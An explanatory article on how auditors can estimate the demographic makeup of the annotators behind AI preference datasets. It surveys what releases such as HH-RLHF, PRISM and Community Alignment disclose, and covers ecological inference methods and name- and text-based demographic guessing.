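# Estimating the demographic composition of undocumented preference and annotator data

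## What preference data record about the people who made them

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more AI responses and a record of which one a judge preferred. Companies that build chatbots train their models on these records to produce more of what people liked. The people who make the judgments, called annotators, may be paid contractors, volunteers, or chatbot users who click on the better of two answers. Many published datasets contain almost nothing about their annotators' age, sex, nationality or schooling.

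When the makers of a preference dataset don't document who the annotators were, an auditor who wants to know whose preferences a model learned has to estimate the annotators' demographics. The possible evidence is published figures about a platform's whole workforce, the words the annotators typed, their spelling and style, and the choices they made. Which of these are available depends on how the makers collected the data and what they released.

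### From a comparison to a trained model

The usual way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave up to six comparisons and a ranking of nine up to 36.

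These comparisons went into a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, training makes the following quantity as small as possible across all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the response the annotator preferred, y_l is the one the annotator rejected, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) converts a difference in scores into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores two points higher, its predicted chance is about 88%. In the last step, OpenAI had the language model answer new prompts and adjusted it to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

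The formula includes the prompt and both responses, but not the person who chose between them. If two annotators disagree about the same pair, their judgments push the scores in opposite directions, and the reward model learns scores somewhere in between. Developers can delete annotator IDs without affecting this method, which helps explain why the IDs are so often missing.

### Who writes, who compares and who instructs

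Three groups of people shaped each comparison in the InstructGPT data. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, contractors ranked the outputs, and researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. The customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this skewed the customer group toward the company's networks.

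Anthropic gave two of these jobs to the same people when it built HH-RLHF, a dataset for training "helpful and harmless" assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how each crowdworker typed messages to a model and, at every turn, picked one of two replies. An auditor who studies those messages is therefore studying the annotators' own words, whereas studying InstructGPT's prompts would mostly provide information about OpenAI's customers.

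Even in HH-RLHF, what workers wrote needs careful interpretation. For the harmlessness half of the data, Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and to choose the *more* harmful reply. A worker who asks for help with a bank robbery is playing a part, so neither the request nor the choice of reply is good evidence of who that worker is.

Instructions can override an annotator's own taste. Anthropic kept its instructions loose and largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions and also screened applicants, in part by how often their rankings agreed with the researchers', with a soft cutoff at 75%. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that project managers and clients often decide which values annotators should apply. A demographic estimate of the annotators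 leaves out the people who told them what to look for.

Some preference datasets have no human annotators. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, describes several ways to make them. A developer can have an AI model rate a set of responses and then pair the best with a worse one, or can use a rule, such as choosing a response with the right answer over one with a wrong answer in mathematics. In other cases, people write the prompts and a model makes the choices, as in an experiment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-4o picked the preferred responses. A demographic classifier would return percentages for any of these datasets, so an auditor has to establish who or what made the choices before estimating anything. That may be impossible from outside for the latest commercial models. Lambert notes that the balance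 between human and AI judgments in their training is unknown.

### What the main releases contain

OpenAI never released the InstructGPT comparisons, but it published a survey of the contractors that became a standard reference. The survey was voluntary and anonymous, and only 19 people answered. Half were men, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, or four people, and Americans made up 17%.

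The ethnicity question shows how much the wording of a form can affect the results. Ten of the 19 respondents chose "Southeast Asian", but only four reported a Southeast Asian nationality, all of them Filipino. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshi respondents probably chose the nearest label.

Anthropic released the HH-RLHF comparisons without identifying the people who made them. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators. Each public record contains a chosen and a rejected version of a dialogue, but nothing shows which records came from the same person. Anthropic's paper reports a survey of the workers. According to the summary in *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), 68% were White, men and women were almost equally represented, about 80% were aged 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Nobody outside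 Anthropic can link these figures to particular judgments.

Volunteers wrote and ranked the conversations in OpenAssistant, a dataset from 2023. Its public files give each message a pseudonymous author ID and a date. But the project merged the volunteers' rankings into a single order, so the ID identifies only the person who wrote a message, not the people who ranked it. Zhang and colleagues count OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF among datasets with unrepresentative annotators, and describe OpenAssistant's text as mostly English and Spanish.

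Preference data also come from public chatbot sites such as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two models and vote for one or declare a tie. The release of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from that site, has no user identifier. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, therefore could not group those conversations by user to get accurate margins of error, and had to group near-identical prompts instead.

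WildChat, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT models, records somewhat more about its users. It contains conversations and no preference comparisons, but developers and auditors use it to see who writes prompts. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) report in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that each conversation has a scrambled ("hashed") version of the user's internet address and an estimated state or region. An address is a poor stand-in for a person, because somebody who writes from home, a café and a library appears three times, and a household may appear only once. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same region that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users.

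Two datasets include information about their annotators. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through the research platform Prolific, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Participants answered questions on age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, command of English, and experience with language models, and described their values in their own words. They then talked to 21 models and rated the replies. Every rating links to a pseudonymous ID and the matching profile. The sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone speaks English. Also, 104 people completed the survey but never held a conversation, so the ratings come from the other 1,396.

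Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, is larger, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons, and at least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts.

| Release | Text | Annotator ID | Time | Country | Demographics |
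|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | Not released | Not released | Not released | Totals for 19 people, in the paper | Totals for 19 people, in the paper |
| HH-RLHF | Yes, typed by the annotators | No | No | No; the paper describes mainly US workers | Totals in the paper |
| OpenAssistant | Yes | For authors of messages, not for rankers | Date of each message | No, only language | No |
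| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Yes | No | No | No, only language | No |
| WildChat | Yes | Hashed internet address | Yes | Estimated from the address | No |
| PRISM | Yes | Yes | November to December 2023 | Birth and residence | Detailed survey |
| Community Alignment | Yes, with many written explanations | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Age, gender, ethnicity |

The annotator ID may be the most useful field in this table after demographics themselves, because it lets an auditor pool everything one person wrote or chose before guessing that person's demographics. HH-RLHF has no annotator IDs, so an auditor has to treat its 169,352 records separately even though they came from only 115 people.

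### What developers disclose, and what they stopped disclosing

Between 2020 and 2022, it was fairly normal for leading laboratories to survey their annotators. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) has answers from 21 labelers, most of whom were White and American. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) gives separate figures for each pool of raters, but it counts volunteers who came to several sessions more than once because Google had removed identities to protect privacy. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports on 324 American crowdworkers whose job was to attack a model in conversation.

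Developers later disclosed less about their annotators. Chalkidis examined the public documentation of six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each, including how the developer hired, selected and trained annotators, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science). Nearly all the good grades went to early papers. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but neither the number of annotators nor their demographics. Google mentioned considering diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data work for Gemini, but didn't make clear whether that included preference data. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention several data-work platforms but give no further details. Chalkidis found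 nothing about annotators for Gemma or Qwen. Claude is the only one of the six families with a public preference dataset, HH-RLHF, which dates from 2022.

Chalkidis considers commercial secrecy a possible reason but gives more weight to three others: developers now fill their reports with new capabilities and test results, they may have little new to say about human feedback, and they rely increasingly on AI judgments. The audit, whose evidence ends in August 2025, also cites journalists' reports that companies outsource much of the human feedback work to poorer countries, which the documentation does not acknowledge.

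The audit mistakenly reports that 53% of InstructGPT's labelers were based in Southeast Asia. That figure is the share of 19 survey respondents who chose an ill-fitting ethnicity category, and the survey table has no question about where people lived.

Other researchers who lack demographic data on their annotators cite figures for a larger population. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025) reports, in response to a standard checklist question, that no annotator demographics were collected, and instead gives statistics from 2018 about all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the crowdwork marketplace.

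As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. This is partly because developers buy comparisons in weekly batches from data vendors, whose default contracts often forbid publication. These developers may never have the annotators' demographic details. Meta's researchers published Community Alignment with a profile of the annotators, but the model card for Meta's Llama 4 refers only to human-generated data from "our vendors".

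### Composition, target population and representativeness

Composition means the share of each demographic group in a dataset. It can be measured by annotators, with every person weighted equally, or by judgments, with each person weighted by the number of judgments they made. Composition by judgments is more informative about what a reward model learned, since the model learns from judgments, but surveys nearly always report composition by annotators.

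The demographic makeup of a group of annotators can look very different when each person is weighted by how much data they produced, because a few people tend to do most of the work. Five of the 56 contractors behind *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, supplied about half of its data. Early in the HH-RLHF project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data.

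The figures in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* leave the share of attacks produced by White workers very uncertain. Of the 324 workers, 79% described themselves as White, which is about 256 people against 68 others. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. If everyone answered the survey and the remaining 274 workers contributed equally, White workers produced 95% of the attacks if all 50 heavy contributors were White, and 19% if none were. The published survey is compatible with any share in that range.

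Counting users instead of conversations can change a finding about content just as much. In WildChat, 34% of English conversations involve requests for fiction, but the share fell to 7.1% when Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user. Of the users who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of those conversations.

A group is over- or under-represented only relative to a target population, the people the dataset is supposed to stand for, and developers have chosen different targets. Anthropic compared its red team with the US census and found that White workers were slightly over-represented (79% against 75.8%) and people with a college degree heavily over-represented (66% against 32.9%). Google compared LaMDA's raters with the product's likely users and found too many aged 25 to 34. Ouyang and colleagues chose everyone who would use InstructGPT or be affected by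 it, and concluded that their contractors were clearly not representative of that population. If the target had been the American public, the main defect would have been that only 17% of the contractors were American, but that share is too high relative to the world's population.

Representativeness is how closely a dataset matches its stated target, in composition or in views. A match in composition holds only for the traits that somebody checked. Community Alignment includes subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues reserve the word "representative" for a separate survey of 15,000 people that also matched education and region.

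It is harder to establish whether labelers' views match other people's. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labelers they had been trained on and 69.6% accurate for the group left out. The small drop suggests that the labelers largely agreed with one another, but it is weak evidence about anyone else because all the labelers had passed the same screening test.

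### How to score a guess about a person

Most methods for recovering composition begin by guessing a trait for each annotator, and a handful of measures describe how good the guesses are. Take 100 annotators, 80 men and 20 women, and an invented classifier that guesses each one's gender from a sample of writing:

| | Guessed "man" | Guessed "woman" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68 | 12 | 80 |
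| Women | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct guesses, (68 + 14)/100, or 82%. The majority baseline is the score from assigning everyone to the most common group without looking at the data. Here, answering "man" every time scores 80%, so the classifier improves on the baseline by two percentage points. Similarly, anyone who knows the HH-RLHF survey can guess "White" for every worker in it and be right 68% of the time.

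Recall is the share of a group's true members whom the classifier assigns to that group. Its recall for women is 14/20, or 70%, compared with zero for the rule that always answers "man". Recall can also vary a great deal with what a classifier looks for. Gupta and colleagues used an AI model to find fiction in WildChat and checked it against 300 conversations they had labelled by hand. The model caught 94% of the requests for fiction but only 69% of the sexually explicit ones.

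The false-positive rate is the share of people outside a group whom the classifier assigns to it. For women it is 15%, because the classifier labels 12 of the 80 men as women. Together with the 14 women it identifies correctly, that makes 26 people labeled as women, when there are only 20 women in the sample. Whether the classifier overcounts or undercounts women depends on the sample's composition. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would label 42.5 people as women on average in a sample of 50 men and 50 women, which is an undercount.

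## Working from figures about the whole workforce

The simplest way to estimate composition requires no guesses about individuals. The auditor finds out which platform or vendor supplied the annotators, looks up published demographics for its workforce, and assumes that the dataset has the same makeup. If 55% of a platform's workers are women, the auditor estimates that women made 55% of the judgments.

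*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* borrows its statistics from a 2018 study of Amazon Mechanical Turk by Difallah and colleagues, in which 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India. Women made up 49% of the whole workforce, but 55% of the Americans and 35% of the Indians. The estimate therefore depends on choosing the right workforce. An auditor would use 49% for a job open to everyone and 55% for a job open only to Americans.

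HH-RLHF allows a rough test, because Anthropic surveyed its workers. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic mainly hired Americans on Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "master" qualification, kept the most prolific of them, and later also hired people through the freelancing site Upwork. An auditor using the American figure would have estimated 55% women, whereas the survey found almost equal numbers of men and women. An error of about five points is reasonable for a free method, but a guess of 50% based on no data would have been closer. The workforce statistics also don't cover ethnicity or schooling.

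### Who could take the job, and who got it

A vendor's name may not be enough to identify the workforce. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives the example of GlobalLogic, which supplies workers for Google projects. GlobalLogic employs some of them directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. A survey of GlobalLogic's own employees would miss everyone on the staffing firms' payrolls.

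Customers also rarely draw on a platform's whole membership. Prolific's page *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down* advertises more than 200,000 active participants and over 300 filters for choosing among them. Applying Prolific's overall demographics to a dataset means assuming that the people who passed the filters resemble those who didn't.

*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) recruited 21 people on Prolific to compare human and AI tutors, filtering for people who had a computer, spoke fluent English and had some teaching experience. To improve the balance of age and gender, the researchers then recruited seven more men and seven more people aged 50 or older. Of the final 35 annotators, 21 were women, 20 were Black and 11 were White. The men-only batch made up half of the men, and without it the group would have been 75% women instead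 of 60%. An auditor who knew the platform but not the filters or the later additions would have had little chance of predicting these figures.

Pay probably also affects who takes a job. Zhang and colleagues report that Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The median wage among the American data workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed was $15 an hour. The demographics of one group may not match those of the other, even though both do "data work".

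Finally, the figures and the dataset should come from about the same time. Prolific's *We recently went viral on TikTok* describes temporarily letting researchers filter participants by the date they joined. Such a filter is useful only if newcomers might differ from existing members, so a survey from before the surge in sign-ups could be a poor guide to data collected a few weeks later.

### What surveys of data workers have found

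Recent surveys put women at around half of American data workers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 of them between April and July 2025. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 52% were women, 39% men and 6% genderqueer or nonbinary, and 80% were White, 10% Hispanic, 9% Asian or Pacific Islander and 8% Black. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports LinkedIn data in which data annotators are split roughly evenly between men and women.

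The two sources probably cover different people, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Median pay for a data annotator is $51,000 in the LinkedIn data. The median wage and hours in the union's survey work out to $22,620 a year, and 45% of the respondents were part-time employees. Someone who rates search results for a few hours a week may never list the job on LinkedIn.

The union's survey has other limits as a stand-in for a particular dataset:

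- **Recruitment.** The organisers tried out the questionnaire on union members, then spread it through social media and worker networks. Workers with grievances may have been more likely to answer. About a third of respondents reported a disability, which could reflect the appeal of working from home or the way the survey reached people.
- **Vendors.** Respondents worked for 28 vendors, or fewer than six people per vendor on average, which is far too few to describe any one company's staff. Nobody knows the size of the global workforce either, so there is no population total to weight the answers to.
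- **Turnover.** The median respondent had been with their employer for one year, and only 21% had stayed longer than three. A vendor's staff in 2025 may include few of the people who compared responses for it in 2022.

Figures from outside the United States are scarcer. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025) observed platform workers at training centres, where four of the 15 people who did data annotation were women. Even if those 15 were a random sample, the true share of women could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 52%. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes a survey of data workers in Kenya. Researchers sent it out in December 2025 through a workers' collective's messaging channel, so it could reach only people who had already joined the channel.

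### When a few people do most of the work

A perfect count of the workforce can still give the wrong composition by judgments. Suppose 600 of 1,000 workers are women, and 100 workers make half the judgments while the other 900 make equal shares of the rest. If all 100 are women, they make 50% of the judgments and the other 500 women make 28% (500/900 of the other half), for a total of 78%. If all 100 are men, women make only 33% of the judgments (600/900 of the other half).

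The share depends entirely on f, the proportion of women among the prolific workers:

women's share of judgments = 0.5f + 0.5 × (600 − 100f)/900 ≈ 0.33 + 0.44f

If f is 60%, as in the whole pool, women make 60% of the judgments. If the prolific workers were a random draw from the pool, women's share would fall between 56% and 64% about 95% of the time. A result near 33% or 78% would require a strong link between gender and workload. Such links are possible, since some people have more free hours than others. In the union's survey, 55% of respondents had at least one other job.

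Community Alignment shows how little the usual summary statistics reveal about workloads. Its median annotator held 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, and dividing total comparisons by the number of annotators gives an average of 65. Although the two comparison figures are close, the busiest tenth of annotators could have made anything from 10% to 58% of the comparisons without changing the median or the total. At the upper end, the work would be at least as concentrated as in the invented pool.

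Anyone can check this for Community Alignment by counting the comparisons under each annotator ID. For a dataset without IDs, an auditor who has only a workforce figure should report a range like the one above, or state the assumption that prolific workers are demographically similar to the others.

### What group totals reveal about group choices

Suppose an auditor does know what share of the judgments women made. The next thing to find out is often whether women and men chose differently. Ecological inference is the attempt to answer such questions, about individuals or subgroups, from totals for whole groups. (Estimating the share of women from the choices themselves is the reverse problem.)

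In 1950, the sociologist William Robinson warned against assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among individuals, an error that became known as the ecological fallacy. American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) illustrates the fallacy with the 1968 presidential election. In North Carolina, the segregationist George Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations. His support came from White voters, and it was higher among those who lived in counties with more Black residents. In a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted said they chose Wallace. Someone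 who saw only the county totals could wrongly conclude that Black voters favoured him. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with larger Black populations.

The same thing could happen with preference data. If batches with more women also have more choices in favour of refusing a request, the reason may be that women are more cautious than men, or that the developer sent more dangerous prompts to those batches, so everyone who worked on them preferred refusals.

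#### The Duncan–Davis bounds

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out in 1953 that totals limit what each group can have done, even without any assumption about behaviour. For example, suppose 100 annotators make one judgment each, 60 of them are women, and 70 judgments favour a refusal. If all 40 men chose the refusal, the other 30 refusals came from women, so 50% of the women chose it. At the other extreme, all 60 women and ten men chose it. The share of women who favoured refusal is therefore between 50% and 100%.

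With X as women's share of the judgments and T as the share of all judgments that favour refusal, the limits are:

lowest possible share = max( 0, (T − (1 − X)) / X )

highest possible share = min( 1, T / X )

By the same reasoning, men favoured refusal between 25% and 100% of the time. The rate for women could have been anywhere from 50 percentage points lower than the rate for men to 75 points higher.

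Here X has to be women's share of the *judgments*, so uncertainty about who did the work also makes it less certain what they chose. If the batch came from the pool of 1,000 with unequal workloads, X could be anywhere from 33% to 78%, and the lower limit for women would fall from 50% to 10%.

The bounds are narrow for a group that includes nearly everybody. If a batch is 95% women and the same 70% of all judgments favoured refusal, then between 68% and 74% of the women's judgments did. For the 5% who are men, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so an auditor worried about a small minority will usually learn nothing from this method.

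The bounds also can't establish that two groups differ. As Moon (2025) explains in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, any set of totals is consistent with everyone in a batch having the same rate, whatever their group. Moon studied the common case where researchers know the total for each trait but not how the traits combine, and found very wide bounds on gaps in exam pass rates in Rhode Island. Annotator surveys often report only these separate totals. In the HH-RLHF survey, 68% of workers were White and about half were women, so White women could have made up anything from 18% to 50% of the workforce.

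#### Goodman's regression

To get a single estimate instead of a range, an analyst has to compare several batches and assume something about how they differ. Leo Goodman proposed a way to do this in 1953. Consider three invented batches of equal size:

| Batch | Women's share of judgments | Judgments favouring refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 70% |
| C | 80% | 80% |

In every batch, the total is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares:

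T = (women's rate) × X + (men's rate) × (1 − X)

Goodman's regression fits a straight line to the batches and extends it to hypothetical batches made up of only one group. Here the line puts the rate of favouring refusal at 90% in an all-female batch and 40% in an all-male batch, an estimated difference of 50 percentage points between women and men.

This estimate assumes that women's average rate is unrelated to how many women are in the batch, and likewise for men. The "neighbourhood model", which David Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1991, assumes instead that women and men in the same batch choose alike, and that all the differences are between batches. Applied to the same table, it gives 72% for women and 67% for men, a gap of less than six points. Both estimates reproduce the totals exactly, so the table provides no reason to prefer either.

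An auditor who relies on one workforce figure can't use Goodman's method, because every batch would get the same estimated share of women and fitting a regression line requires shares that differ. To learn more than the Duncan–Davis bounds show, the auditor needs separate composition figures for different batches, countries or vendors.

#### King's model

Gary King's 1997 model combines Goodman's regression with the Duncan–Davis bounds. It treats each batch's pair of rates, one for women and one for men, as a draw from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. The model produces an estimate for each batch as well as for the whole dataset, and it rules out impossible answers, which Goodman's regression can easily give. When Kuriwaki and McCartan fitted that regression to voting data from a Wisconsin congressional district, it implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had also backed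 the Republican candidate for the House.

But King's basic model still relies on Goodman's assumption that a group's rates are unrelated to its share of the batch, and it adds an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the dangerous prompts went to the batches with more women, its estimates will be wrong in much the same way as Goodman's.

### Weaker assumptions and narrower ranges

Some researchers have looked for assumptions that narrow the bounds but are easier to defend than Goodman's. In *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) allowed each group's rate to vary linearly with the group's share of the population. They tested this on 459 datasets with known answers. Where the data met their conditions, the new ranges were about 45% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds and contained the right answer more than 97% of the time. However,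 they excluded datasets in which the two methods gave ranges that didn't overlap, and their datasets averaged 5,165 areas each, whereas a preference dataset may have only a handful of batches.

Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, make assumptions only about the direction of differences. One assumption, which they call contextual reinforcement, is that differences between groups in the same place run in the same direction as differences between places. In the three invented batches, this would mean that if women favour refusal more than men in the same batch, people of either gender also favour it more in batches with more women. By their formulas, the true gap would then lie between the neighbourhood model's answer and Goodman's, about six to 50 points, which is a wide range but excludes zero.

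Elzayn and colleagues used this approach to compare Covid-19 vaccination among Democrats and Republicans. They estimated a rate of 61–81% for Democrats and 33–56% for Republicans. Their range for the difference was about 67% narrower than the range from totals alone. About a million health records linked to voter registration supported their assumption. An auditor could look for similar evidence in PRISM or Community Alignment, which include both individual choices and demographics, though a pattern among those annotators might not hold for another vendor's annotators.

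### Testing the methods against known answers

North Carolina records the race and party of each registered voter, so Kuriwaki and McCartan could apply the methods to totals from 2,465 precincts and check the results against the individual records. In those records, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's model estimated a gap of 72 points. Every method they tried overestimated Democratic registration among Black voters, by roughly 10 to 20 points.

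The errors arose largely because Black voters in mostly Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere. Those precincts have the most influence on the line's value at 100%. If women in mostly female batches favored refusals more than women elsewhere did, an auditor would overestimate the gap between women and men for the same reason.

A model that can handle more than two categories did worse still when one category was tiny. Registered Libertarians were only 0.6% of voters, but when Kuriwaki and McCartan counted them separately, the model's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters was off by more than 40 percentage points. Preference data can have small categories too, such as ties or nonbinary annotators.

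#### Confounders and linearity

The usual remedy is to control for confounders, which here are factors related to both a group's share and its members' choices. In North Carolina, White voters in cities were less Republican than those in the countryside, and cities also had a different racial makeup. Controlling for income, education, age, population density and distance from a city reduced the error in the estimated gap by about six points, but most of the error remained.

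Results were better in Miami. In a companion paper, *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) used totals from 1,759 precincts to estimate Republican registration by race. Without controls, they overestimated it by nine points among both White and Hispanic voters and got negative estimates for Black and Asian voters. With a large set of controls, including the share of Hispanic residents of Cuban origin, the error fell to two points for White voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters. Cuban origin mattered because 40% of Hispanic voters in mainly Cuban areas were Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere.

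For preference data, plausible confounders include the prompt's topic and language, the date, and the instructions. An auditor can often tell the topic and language from the text, but perhaps only the developer and the vendor know the instructions.

A property that Kuriwaki and McCartan call linearity makes it easier to control for confounders. A batch's total is always a weighted average of its groups' rates, so once the analyst has accounted for all the confounders, the total must be a linear function of the groups' shares. The analyst therefore doesn't have to guess whether to square the share of women or take its logarithm. Only the confounders' effects can have an unknown shape, and the model has to let each confounder affect women and men differently.

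A straight line is still hard to estimate if all the batches have a similar demographic makeup. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that estimates of gender gaps in elections tend to be unstable because most places have nearly equal numbers of men and women. If every batch were between 45% and 55% women, an auditor would have to extend the line a long way to reach 100%, and a small error in its slope would cause a large error in the estimate. Adding controls can make this worse. If one vendor's batches come mostly from women and consist entirely of medical prompts, controlling for topic removes most of the variation in gender that the method needs.

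#### Sensitivity analysis

No analyst can be sure of having controlled for everything. McCartan and Kuriwaki developed a statistical test of the main assumption but warn that it has limited power, and mainly recommend asking how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. They introduced the first such sensitivity analysis for aggregate data, which limits the error as follows:

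size of error ≤ ρ × S × C_γ × C_α

S is a scale the analyst calculates from the data. C_γ reflects how much of the unexplained variation in choices the missing confounder would account for, and C_α reflects, very roughly, how much of the remaining variation in group shares it would account for. The correlation ρ can't exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives the worst case. If S were 0.5, C_γ were 0.3 and C_α were 0.4, the error would be at most 0.06, or six percentage points. An error that large would hardly matter for an estimated gap of 50 points, but it could account for all of a five-point gap.

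To judge which values are realistic, the analyst can leave out a known confounder and see how much bias one of similar strength could cause. In North Carolina, this bias was less than ten points for each confounder Kuriwaki and McCartan had measured, so they remained confident that Black and White voters differed. In the Wallace data, leaving out a county's state could shift the estimate by nearly 100 points. An auditor could do the same with prompt topic, then consider whether something unrecorded, such as a change of instructions between batches, might matter as much.

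## Guessing demographics from what annotators write

Workforce figures describe groups, but an annotator's writing may contain clues to that individual's age, gender or country. An auditor can search the text for direct statements of these traits, look up the writer's name, use a classifier trained on other people's writing, or have a language model guess.

All these methods need text that the annotators wrote themselves. A comparison dataset contains none if customers wrote the prompts, AI models wrote the responses, and the annotators only chose between them. The methods suit datasets in which annotators wrote their own prompts, such as HH-RLHF and PRISM, or explained their choices, as many did for Community Alignment.

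### Statements about oneself

The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I am 25" or "as a mother". It needs no training data, only a list of patterns or a language model that can recognise such statements.

Few messages mention the writer's age or gender. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected 1.24 million messages that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had sent to ChatGPT. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model to flag messages that revealed something personal. It flagged 34.5% of them, most often for details of work, study or habits. It filed only 1.5% of the flagged messages under age and 0.3% under gender, or about one in 200 and one in 1,000 of all messages. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the model had to choose a single category for each message and might have filed "I'm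 a 40-year-old teacher" under work.

Some first-person statements are not true of the person who typed them. One of the ChatGPT messages is a riddle whose speaker claims to be a bird, a fruit and a person. People may also write in someone else's voice when they want a story or a cover letter, and HH-RLHF's workers did so when they tried to provoke the model.

A more serious problem is that people who mention a trait may differ from people who don't. Suppose 500 women and 500 men annotated a dataset, and 3% of the women mention their gender but only 1% of the men do. The auditor finds 15 women and 5 men, and estimates that 75% of the annotators are women. With ten times as many annotators, the auditor would find 150 women and 50 men, and would be more confident in the same wrong estimate.

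### Names

A name-based classifier looks up a first name in records of how many women and men have it. It often needs a country as well, because a name like Andrea is usually a man's in Italy and a woman's in Germany. Surnames can provide similar evidence about ethnicity.

In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) applied a tool called genderComputer to people who had answered questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. About a million of them had given both a name and a location. The tool assigned a gender to 622,995 people and classified 11% of them as women. That share looks plausible, because women made up about 10% of respondents to Stack Overflow's surveys between 2015 and 2022.

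The tool was less reliable for individual women. The researchers had crowd workers classify a sample of names, and genderComputer agreed with the workers 84% of the time overall but recognised only 59% of the names the workers considered female. The researchers then decided that the workers had misclassified nine names, and correcting those alone raised the 59% to 83%. The test also measured agreement about names, not people's actual gender, so if a woman used a man's name to avoid prejudice, classifying her as a man would count as correct.

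Language models can also guess demographics from names. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave GPT-5 only the usernames and display names of 263 American users of X. It guessed gender correctly for 94% of them, race for 69%, and which of six age groups they belonged to for 35%. From usernames alone, it guessed gender correctly for 91%, compared with 84% and 78% for two older name classifiers. These scores probably overstate accuracy for ordinary users, because the researchers kept only people whose traits seemed clear. They also used first names as part of the evidence for each person's gender, so GPT-5 could score well by drawing the same conclusions from the same names.

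Auditors of preference data can rarely use this method. The main releases identify annotators by a code or not at all, so only a vendor or the project could supply names. A name inside a prompt, such as the signature on a letter somebody wants rewritten, may not be the annotator's.

### Classifiers trained on other people's writing

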